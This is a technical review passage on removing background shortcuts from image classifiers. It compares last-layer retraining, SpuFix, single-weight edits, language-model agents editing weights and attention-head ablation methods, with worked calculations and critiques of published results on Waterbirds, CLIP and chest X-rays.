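$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the balanced set, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so a feature that encodes only the background doesn't help to predict the label. The penalty then pushes its weight to zero.

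A balanced set of Waterbirds validation pictures contains only 532 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With more weights than pictures, the regression could fit the labels in many different ways, so the penalty matters a lot. It raised DFR's worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%, compared with 74.9% for the unrepaired model.

Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but this average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background helps predict the label.

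DFR can also repair models with very low worst-group accuracy. It raised this accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0% in a network trained with an unusual setting, and from 31.9% to 89.9% in a network trained without any mismatched pictures.

The method also worked on ImageNet-9, the nine-class background test. The researchers took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted a new final layer on ordinary pictures. The model scored 92% on objects against black but only 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Fitting the layer on pictures with random backgrounds instead improved accuracy on such pictures and on objects pasted onto paintings, which the fitting had not included. When the researchers fitted the layer on both random-background and ordinary pictures, the model kept most of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

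### Where the useful features come from

On Waterbirds, DFR relies heavily on features learned from ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird species. The networks above started from ImageNet weights. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, which DFR raised to only 53.9%. DFR reached 88.7% with an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds.

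The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that training on biased data teaches a network about the object. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, which may be too few to learn good bird features from scratch. The result on CelebA, a much larger collection where the task is to recognise blond hair, is stronger evidence: DFR reached 85.0% without ImageNet pretraining.

The features can also fail when the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the object. One test used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new final layer could not recover the vehicle well if the digit always matched the label in training, but it could if the two matched 99% of the time.

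### The need for balanced pictures

To create balanced groups, someone must label both the object and the background. Earlier work had suggested that these labels might be unnecessary, because retraining the final layer sometimes helped even when the new pictures were as imbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why it helped.

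The first hypothesis was that training makes all pictures of a class collapse towards the same feature vector, which mostly reflects the majority group. New pictures wouldn't collapse, so a final layer fitted on them might be fairer. The evidence did not support this, since features did not seem to collapse within the usual length of training.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining on pictures with the same group balance as the training set did no better than standard training, while retraining on better-balanced pictures greatly improved worst-group accuracy. Two methods that appear to work without group labels turned out to improve the balance indirectly.

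One approach balances only the classes. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the pictures. Discarding landbirds until each class has 1,113 pictures raises that share to 2.5%, but 95% of the waterbirds are still on water.

The other method, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to pictures that the original model gets wrong:

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

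where $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's probability for the correct class, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of pictures in that class and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 4$, a waterbird with a probability of 0.10 counts about 35 times as much as one with 0.99. Since waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 19 to 1, a factor of this size can roughly balance them if the model's errors are mostly on the mismatched pictures.

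Reweighting pictures doesn't add new information, however. Hill and colleagues hold out 20% of the Waterbirds training set for retraining, which would include only about 11 waterbirds on land. A model's owner is likely to do better by finding or making more mismatched pictures than by reweighting so few.

### Whether a new final layer is sufficient

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated DFR on Waterbirds and applied it to the ISIC skin photographs, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to create the missing group.

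| Group | Accuracy before DFR (%) | Accuracy after DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |

The Waterbirds results show a real reduction in background reliance. The background drop shrank from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds and from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose, whereas a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" would have lowered it.

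The skin result is much less convincing. On pictures without patches, accuracy rose by 21.5 points for malignant lesions and fell by 16.6 points for benign ones. The mean of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so most of the gain in the worst group came from predicting "malignant" more often.

In both classes, accuracy after DFR was also much higher on images with patches than on those without. One likely explanation is that the new layer learned to tell real patches from pasted ones. Every benign patch in the balanced set was real and every malignant patch was pasted, so this difference predicted the label perfectly. Anyone who balances groups by editing images should therefore edit both classes the same way.

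Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons. Some responded only to lesions and others only to patches, and DFR could drop the patch neurons. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion only when no patch was present, and otherwise responded to the patch. The evidence consists of activation maps for a few chosen pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

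A small calculation shows why mixed features matter. Let $u$ be the direction in which the features change with the object and $v$ the direction in which they change with the background. A score that ignores the background needs $w \cdot v = 0$. Among weight vectors of length 1 that satisfy this, the strongest possible response to the object is

$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1,\; w \cdot v = 0} w \cdot u = \lVert u \rVert \sin\theta,$$

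where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. If the directions are at right angles, removing the background costs nothing. At 30 degrees, half of the object signal is lost, and the model will make more errors on birds that are hard to recognise anyway.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, proves a more general limit: if the earlier layers stay fixed, the squared error of any linear edit is at least the part of the desired outputs that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. With 532 pictures and 2,048 features, this bound is usually zero because some choice of weights can produce any outputs on those pictures. An owner would need more pictures than features to learn anything from the bound.

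A model can also keep relying on the background after a repair that corrects most of its answers, as happened when Wang and Lu retrained the final layer. The background affects accuracy only when its effect is large enough to change an answer, so a model can correctly classify most birds on mismatched backgrounds even though its scores still depend on the background.

The limit of retraining only the final layer is clearer with texture. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retraining the model's final layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

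DFR is therefore often sufficient to correct most errors on mismatched pictures, but not to make a model ignore the background.

### SpuFix

DFR replaces all the final-layer weights. SpuFix, from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, keeps them and subtracts the contribution of one misleading feature from one class score. For example, it can stop a bird feeder from raising the score for "hummingbird".

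The method starts by multiplying each feature by its weight for class $c$, which gives the vector $p(x) = w_c \odot h(x)$. The entries of $p$ add up to the class score, apart from the constant $b_c$. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions $v_l$ along which $p$ varies most among the training pictures of that class. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$ over those pictures, component $l$ contributes

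$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\,\big((p(x) - \bar{p}) \cdot v_l\big)$$

to the score, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the original score. If $S_c$ is the set of misleading components, the corrected score is

$$s_c'(x) = s_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

A person decides which components belong in $S_c$. The researchers selected ten components for each class. For each component, they displayed the five training pictures with the largest $\alpha_l$, heatmaps, and an image generated to maximise $\alpha_l$. They counted a component as misleading if these consistently showed something other than the object. Reviewing all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours and, after a second person's check, gave 322 misleading features in 233 classes.

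The researchers did this work once, on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. To transfer the result to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. SpuFix computes this direction in closed form, without further labelling.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the mean score (AUC) on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

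| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8 | 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The correction removed 36% of the ranking errors in the robust ResNet-50 but only 8% in ConvNeXt-L and 3% in its pretrained version. The first figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers collected the test pictures by searching for high values of $\alpha_l$ in the robust network, and SpuFix subtracts the most from those pictures. SpuFix takes little effort and does almost no harm in the stronger models, but it improves them only slightly.

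SpuFix also works poorly on very common backgrounds, because its formula measures each contribution relative to the class average. Suppose a feature adds $f$ to the score when it is present and appears in a share $q$ of the class's training pictures. The average includes $qf$, so SpuFix subtracts only $(1-q)f$ and leaves $qf$ in place. The bird feeder is visible in about 15% of hummingbird pictures, so the correction could remove about 85% of its effect. In the Waterbirds dataset, water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds, so the correction would remove only 5% of its effect.

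### Editing a single weight

Hakemi and colleagues change only one weight per class. They treat the background as a hidden class inside the real ones, find the weight most responsible for recognising the background, and change that weight in the original model.

1. Copy the model, give the copy a new final layer, and train only that layer to classify backgrounds.
2. Score every connection in the new layer by its importance for the background in question.
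3. Take the connection with the highest score and find the same connection in the original model.
4. Replace its weight using a formula.

For each connection $e$, let $A_c(e)$ be the total activation over all pictures of class $c$ and $G_c(e)$ the total size of the loss gradients. The score is

$$\mathrm{SCA}_c(e) = \frac{H(G(e))}{H(A(e))}\,G_c(e)\,A_c(e),$$

where $H$ is the entropy across classes, which is low when a few classes account for most of the total. The score therefore favours connections that are active and influential for class $c$ but not very active for other classes.

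The replacement formula comes from geometry. If $w$ is the weight vector for a class, Hakemi and colleagues change its entry $w_j$ so that the extended vectors $(w, -1)$ and $(w', -1)$ are at right angles. Setting their dot product to zero gives

$$w_j^* = -\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

Because this can be a drastic change, they add a strength $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_j' = r\,w_j^* + (1-r)\,w_j.$$

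On Waterbirds, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2%. That is only 0.3 points above the published DFR result, or about two birds in a group of 642. On CelebA it reached 84.9%, compared with 88.3% for DFR.

On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 78.3%. Hakemi and colleagues used a version in which the training images show dogs with benches and bikes and cats with sofas and beds, while the test images show both animals with shelves.

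### What the formula does to the weight

Hakemi and colleagues describe the edit as neutralising a feature, but a neuron stops affecting a class score when its weight is zero, not when the old and new weight vectors are at right angles. The following numbers are an independent calculation from their formula and don't appear in their paper. Take a weight of $w_j = 0.1$ in a vector with $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 1$. Full replacement gives

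$$w_j^* = -\frac{1 - 0.01 + 1}{0.1} = -19.9,$$

so the new weight at strength $r$ is $0.1 - 20r$.

| Strength $r$ | New weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 1% | −0.1 |
| 13% | −2.5 |
| 100% | −19.9 |

A strength of 0.5% already removes the neuron's contribution. Anything stronger reverses it, so that a sign of water becomes evidence against "waterbird".

In general, the weight reaches zero at

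$$r_0 = \frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1}.$$

Hakemi and colleagues report best strengths of 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, which must be percentages because $r$ can't exceed 1. At 13%, the weight changes sign unless it accounts for more than 13% of the vector's squared length. The average share among 2,048 weights is 0.05%, so the successful Waterbirds edit almost certainly reversed the weight's sign.

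Reversal can still reduce background reliance, because the edited neuron can offset the other neurons' response to the background. Suppose that moving a bird from land to water raises the chosen neuron by 0.4, while the other neurons together add 1 to the "waterbird" score. Giving the chosen neuron a weight of −2.5 cancels this exactly. But if the other neurons still add 1 and a particular lake raises the chosen neuron by only 0.2, half of the effect remains. If an ocean raises it by 0.8, the water lowers the "waterbird" score by 1. The repair may therefore depend on the type of scene, and an owner should test it on each type separately.

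The overall Waterbirds result is still good. If the worst group has an accuracy of 93.2%, no background drop can exceed 6.8 points. A simple shift towards one class could not achieve this. The MetaShift result is harder to interpret because the test has only two groups, dogs with shelves and cats with shelves. ResNet-50 features are never negative, so a large negative weight lowers a class score on every picture where the neuron is active. This could improve accuracy on dogs by making the model predict "cat" less often, whatever the background.

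### What the single edit needs

The copy's final layer needs its own training data. For Waterbirds, Hakemi and colleagues used 16,788 pictures, and the copy then classified backgrounds with 92.85% accuracy. These pictures don't have to come from the original training set, which is useful to an owner who doesn't have that set.

The method is listed as needing no group annotations, but choosing the strength does require group labels. Hakemi and colleagues reject a strength if it lowers average accuracy too much relative to the gain in the worst group, or if another group becomes the worst. Both checks require knowing the label and background of each picture. The method might still need fewer labelled pictures than DFR, because it uses group labels to choose only one number, while DFR uses them to fit thousands of weights.

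A single connection is also not always specific enough. Hakemi and colleagues trained a model to separate odd from even handwritten digits and then removed one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares most of its features with 8. Forests and lakes could cause the same problem if their features also help the model recognise birds.

### Edits by language-model agents

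The methods described so far use a fixed algorithm to compute the new weights. A recent alternative uses a language model to inspect the network and choose what to change. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested five language models as editors in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

For each task, the agent received five or eight pictures with the labels they should get, plus 64 pictures whose predictions should stay the same. It could see only the network's responses to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. It could read and overwrite weights anywhere in the network but could not use gradients. It had at most 20 test runs, 30 weight readings and 8 edits.

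Almost all the edits were in the final layer. GPT-6 Astra changed its weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308. Opus typically made a rank-one change that moved evidence from one class to another,

$$W' \approx W + \beta\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\,d^{\top},$$

where $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ select the rows of the two classes and $d$ contains the features that best distinguish the pictures to change from the others. It usually altered only 2% to 8% of the features. The agents probably preferred this layer because the effect of a change there is easy to predict without gradients, so their choice is weak evidence that it is the best place for a repair.

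Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by its success rate minus its rate of side effects. Waterbirds was the hardest dataset. The two leading agents had mean scores between 0.33 and 0.50 on it for networks with standard training, and between 0.59 and 0.82 on most other tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 points, a far larger drop than Santurkar and colleagues allowed for their rank-one edits.

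On Waterbirds, the agents had to move one species to the other class, which may be hard because training on two labels does little to make a network distinguish species within a class. The other tasks were moving object classes, correcting confusions between two classes and correcting misclassified sketches. None of the tasks involved removing a background. An agent could try to correct misclassified waterbirds on land in the same way, but success would not show that the model relied less on the background.

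Ropinski and Kranz prepared a network for final-layer edits by simulating them during training, which raised Astra's score on a Waterbirds ResNet-18 from 0.40 to 0.63. Applying this method to a finished model requires further training.

It is also unclear whether the language model is necessary. Yao compared agents to a fixed algorithm at repairing networks with deliberately damaged weights. In one test, the algorithm repaired a vision transformer in all five trials, while an agent with 27 billion parameters succeeded in three. That agent was much smaller than the leading models, though, and damaged weights are a different fault from a learned shortcut. DFR is already a fixed algorithm with good results on background reliance, so the most useful comparison would give an agent and DFR the same balanced pictures.

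## Switching off or correcting attention heads

A new final layer reweights features that the network has already combined. In a vision transformer, the owner can intervene before they are combined, because the final image vector is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks. If some heads mostly contribute information about the scene, the owner can remove their contributions and keep the rest.

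### Splitting the image vector

Gandelsman and colleagues write CLIP's image vector, apart from normalisation, as

$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h}(I) + \sum_l m^l(I).$$

Here $z^0$ is the class token's starting value, $c^{l,h}$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the contribution of that layer's MLP block. The matrix $P$ maps vectors into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Each attention head's contribution is itself a sum over positions in the picture:

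$$c^{l,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, P\, W\, z_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the class token pays to position $i$, $z_i$ is the vector at that position, and the head's matrix $W$ determines what it passes on.

If $t_w$ and $t_l$ are CLIP's text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", each attention head adds $(t_w - t_l)\cdot c^{l,h}$ to the difference between the two scores. A single run of the model gives all these terms, so testing the removal of any set of heads takes only addition. COAR, in contrast, needs a new run for every ablation.

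These terms measure only direct effects. An attention head can also influence the answer by changing the input to later layers, and that influence appears in the sum as part of the later layers' contributions.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation on base, large and huge CLIP models (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14) to find out which terms matter. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also had little effect. In ViT-L/14, this leaves 64 attention heads to examine.

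### Labelling attention heads with text

Because the contributions are in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, text can describe them. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, finds a list of descriptions for each attention head:

1. Collect the head's contributions to many pictures.
2. Encode a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. The researchers used 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT.
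3. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
4. Subtract that description's direction from all the contributions and all the remaining descriptions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

The fourth step keeps the list from filling with near-synonyms. The researchers used 60 descriptions for each late attention head in ViT-L/14, kept only the parts of the contributions that the descriptions captured, and mean-ablated everything else. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

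A person then reads each list and labels the head. The top descriptions for one head in ViT-L/14 include "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", so the researchers labelled it "locations". Other heads specialise in colours, shapes or counting, but many have no clear role.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates the slow step of reading the lists by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples. It also scores how entangled each model's heads are. Two ViT-L/14 models scored about 0.35, while four smaller models scored 0.44 to 0.54, so larger models may be easier to repair by removing whole heads.

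### Removing the location heads

For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all late heads they had labelled as encoding locations. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired CLIP | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads, best of five | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
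| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The location heads did better than the random heads in all three models, even though keeping the best of five trials favours the random control. The ViT-L/14 result is impressive for an edit that needs no training and no labelled bird images. The ViT-H/14 result is unimpressive because guessing between two classes would give 50%.

Editing the random heads also raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points in ViT-L/14, perhaps by shifting predictions towards one class. Some of the gain from editing the location heads may therefore not come from the model relying less on the background.

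### Models other than CLIP

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, and some have more complicated layers. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, solve the second problem with an algorithm that works backwards from the final vector through the model's recorded computations and splits every linear step into a sum. To interpret the contributions $c_i$, they train one linear map $f_i$ per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same picture. The training minimises

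$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \rVert_F,$$

and needs no labels. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component that mainly encodes shape doesn't appear to encode texture after the mapping.

They scored every combination of component and feature instead of giving each component one label. "Location", for example, was defined by seven words, including "sea", "forest" and "marsh". The score measures how closely a component's contribution follows the model's full output along the directions of the feature's words. For Waterbirds, they mean-ablated the ten components most strongly tied to location but not to birds.

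They also rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that contain birds, which make the test unfair because a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a duck. They report accuracy for all four groups, so readers can calculate how much the background lowers accuracy before and after the edit.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Drop for waterbirds (points) | Drop for landbirds (points) |
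|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.3 → 6.8 | 41.4 → 11.3 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 25.2 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 9.4 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 18.5 → 3.3 | 15.0 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.7 → 0.8 | 2.9 → 1.9 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 15.5 → 11.8 | 10.1 → 7.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 16.3 → 12.8 | 19.3 → 12.9 |

Accuracy rose on both mismatched groups in every model. A shift towards one class can't explain this, so it is better evidence than the worst-group figures alone. But CLIP's accuracy fell on birds in their usual surroundings, from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds over water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds over land. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the background had been helping on those pictures. Some may have occurred because the ablated components also carried information about the birds.

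The edit helped Swin and MaxViT less. The researchers split these models into 134 and 156 components, compared with 65 for DeiT and the two DINO models, so ten components are a smaller share of them. Single components in both models also respond only weakly to any one feature, although groups of them encode it well.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Text labels show what an attention head encodes, but not whether it causes errors. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, choose heads by their effect on right and wrong answers instead. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, has six steps:

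1. Take the pictures in which bird and background conflict, and separate those that CLIP classifies correctly from those it doesn't.
2. For each picture, calculate every head's direct contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to the other class. Record only the head with the highest value.
3. For each head $h$, calculate how often it comes top among the wrong answers, $a_{\text{wrong}}(h)$, and among the right ones, $a_{\text{right}}(h)$.
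4. Mark the head for ablation if $a_{\text{wrong}}(h) - a_{\text{right}}(h) > \gamma$, and for correction if $a_{\text{right}}(h) - a_{\text{wrong}}(h) > \gamma$. The threshold $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the number of heads that ever come top.
5. Mean-ablate the first set of heads.
6. Strengthen the evidence about the bird in the second set.

When CLIP misclassifies a waterbird on land, the background has influenced the prediction more than the bird has, so the top head is likely to carry the background's influence. When CLIP classifies such a picture correctly, the top head is more likely to carry information about the bird. The paper's notation is inconsistent about whether step 2 uses the predicted or the correct class, but only the predicted class would identify the heads responsible for an error.

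Restricting the search to conflicting pictures is important. When Yeo and colleagues searched all the pictures instead, the method mixed up the two sets of heads in ViT-B/16 and strengthened the wrong ones. Worst-group accuracy was 15%, compared with 73.3% when the search used only conflicting pictures.

For the last step, they ask the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two classes. Each difference gives a pair of short texts, and the normalised difference between their CLIP vectors is a direction $u$. The correction to a head's contribution $z$ is

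$$z' = z + (u \cdot z)\,u,$$

which doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. An owner should check the list by hand. The paper's example of a pair is "water background" and "land background", and doubling that direction would strengthen the fault.

#### Heads that encode the background and heads that link it to the class

Yeo and colleagues then looked for the heads that CLIP uses to name the background, and found that they were different from the heads marked for ablation. Ablating the background-naming heads made CLIP much worse at naming the background, while ablating the marked heads did much less harm. The marked heads also mattered little when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

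The researchers conclude that the marked heads link the background to the class, rather than encoding the background. If so, they are good targets, because the model can lose the misleading link and still recognise scenes. However, ablating them could do little harm just because they carry less information of any kind. In a test of gender bias, the two roles were not separate, and the same heads both encoded gender and linked it to occupations.

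#### Results

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with TextSpan and two methods that adjust whole vectors instead of single heads. Roboshot uses a language model to list harmful concepts, removes them from the image vector, and strengthens helpful ones. Ortho-Cali changes the text vectors so that descriptions differing only in the background have similar vectors.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
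|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Correction only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Locate-Then-Correct had the best result in all three models, although its lead over Ortho-Cali in ViT-L/14 was only 1.3 points. Random heads gave poor results, so the choice of heads matters.

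Most of the improvement came from strengthening heads, not from switching them off. When heads were only switched off, choosing them automatically worked about as well as hand labelling in two models and 10 points worse in ViT-L/14, where the automatic method removed only one head. Strengthening heads reduces errors without making the model use the background any less. Suppose the bird adds 1 to the correct class's score and the background adds 1.5 to the wrong one. Doubling the bird's contribution corrects the answer, but the background still adds 1.5.

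TextSpan's result also varies between studies. In ViT-L/14 it reached 72.9% for Gandelsman and colleagues but 61.8% for Yeo and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams worded CLIP's prompts differently or classified different heads as location heads. Locate-Then-Correct's result varies with the list of visual differences used. Across three lists, its worst-group accuracy in ViT-H/14 averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

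The method needs bird and background labels to find the pictures where the two conflict, and Yeo and colleagues had 240 such pictures. When they used CLIP's predictions in place of the background labels, worst-group accuracy was slightly higher in the two larger models, at 75.5% and 73.7%, but only 61.8% in ViT-B/16.

When Yeo and colleagues ablated the heads they had found on Waterbirds, accuracy on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals in uncommon surroundings rose by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points in the three models. With 5,926 pictures, the first two gains could easily be noise. TextSpan lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

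### CIGMA

Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, score attention heads by how much their removal reduces the effect of the background on the model's output. Their method needs neither text labels nor pictures in which object and background conflict. It uses only pictures that the model classifies correctly:

1. For each picture, find a small region that is enough to keep the model's output almost unchanged. The method optimises a 32 × 32 mask for this and treats the top 35% of pixels as foreground.
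2. Make one version of the picture without the foreground and one without the background, filling the gaps with the picture's average colour.
3. Measure how far the model's class probabilities move in each case.
4. Switch off one attention head at a time and repeat the background measurement.
5. Rank the heads by how much the effect of the background falls, and permanently switch off the top 16.

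The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most $\log 2$. If $q$ is the original output, the foreground and background information gains are

$$\mathrm{FIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{\text{no foreground}}), \qquad \mathrm{BIG} = \mathrm{JS}(q, q_{\text{no background}}).$$

The background influence ratio compares them:

$$\mathrm{BIR} = \frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG} + \mathrm{BIG}}.$$

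A ratio above 0.5 means that removing the background changes the output more than removing the foreground does. The score of head $h$ is the average of $\mathrm{BIG} - \mathrm{BIG}^{(-h)}$, where $\mathrm{BIG}^{(-h)}$ is computed without that head. CIGMA removes the head by setting its weights to zero, so later layers also lose its output and the score includes the head's indirect effects.

Scoring $LH$ heads takes about $253 + 2LH$ runs per picture, or 541 for a model with 144 heads, plus the backward passes that optimise the mask. The head rankings were stable across different samples of pictures, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

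*CIGMA* tested three models that answer questions about images on three standard datasets of small pictures. Accuracy rose by between 7.6 and 24.8 points, and the background influence ratio fell by between 79.5% and 88.1%. On Waterbirds, switching off 16 attention heads in InternVL2-26B raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2% and average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%.

The Waterbirds result is the most relevant, because the test pictures separate bird from background. The ratio is less convincing evidence, because Step 1 defines the foreground as whatever the model needs rather than the object. If a model recognises waterbirds by the water, the mask can include the water, and the ratio will be low even though the model relies on the background. The head score also ignores changes in FIG, so a head may score well because removing it makes the model less sensitive to the whole picture.

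The experiments on groups of layers are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Of the 16 heads, 4 were in early layers, 8 in middle layers and 4 in late layers. Switching off each group alone reduced the ratio by 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018 respectively, a total of 0.068. The reported percentages imply that switching off all 16 heads reduced it by at least 0.27 on average. Switching off any one group also lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, whereas switching off all 16 heads raised it substantially. Strong interactions between heads could explain this, but Maliha and Hougen don't show that they do.

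### A null result on chest X-rays

Hospitals often print text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier can learn to use it as a clue to the diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of a ViT-Base/16 for one that attends to such text. They singled out head 10 in layer 8. On one X-ray, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, 68 times as much as if its attention were spread evenly. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended at least twice as much to the corner as to the centre.

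The researchers then filled the corner with plausible tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 affected pictures and hardly changed in the others, so the text does attract this head's attention.

But switching the head off changed diagnoses about as often for the affected X-rays as for the others. In a version of the model trained to recognise chest conditions, the predicted label changed for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). A second classifier gave a similar null result. Switching off two more heads changed the predictions for 9.8% of the affected X-rays and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532).

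Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, so the model can use the text without these three heads. Their data fit another explanation equally well, which is that the model attends to the text but doesn't use it. Attention is only one factor in a head's effect. Through a given head, position $i$ changes the difference between two class scores by

$$\alpha_i\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot W z_i,$$

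where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. A corner patch with $\alpha_i = 0.35$ has no direct effect if the dot product is 0, while a lung patch with $\alpha_i = 0.02$ and a dot product of 5 adds 0.1.

The researchers used the filled-in X-rays only to measure attention, but they could also have checked whether filling in the corner changes the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the model doesn't rely on the text and needs no repair. If it does, some other path must carry the information. The two extra heads don't rule out either explanation, because the researchers chose them for their focused attention, not for attending to text.

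The test could also have missed a moderate effect. Switching off the first head changed only ten labels, six of them in the affected group. The difference between the groups is therefore uncertain by about 6 points either way.

### Redundancy between attention heads

Redundancy is still a problem for this kind of repair, because several heads can contribute to the same error. Suppose six heads each add 0.5 to the wrong class's score because of the background, while the bird adds 2 to the correct class's score. The correct class loses by 1. Removing one head reduces the deficit to 0.5, but the label stays wrong, so a test that counts changed labels shows no effect. Removing three heads corrects the label. An owner should therefore measure changes in the scores, which show each head's contribution even when the label doesn't change.

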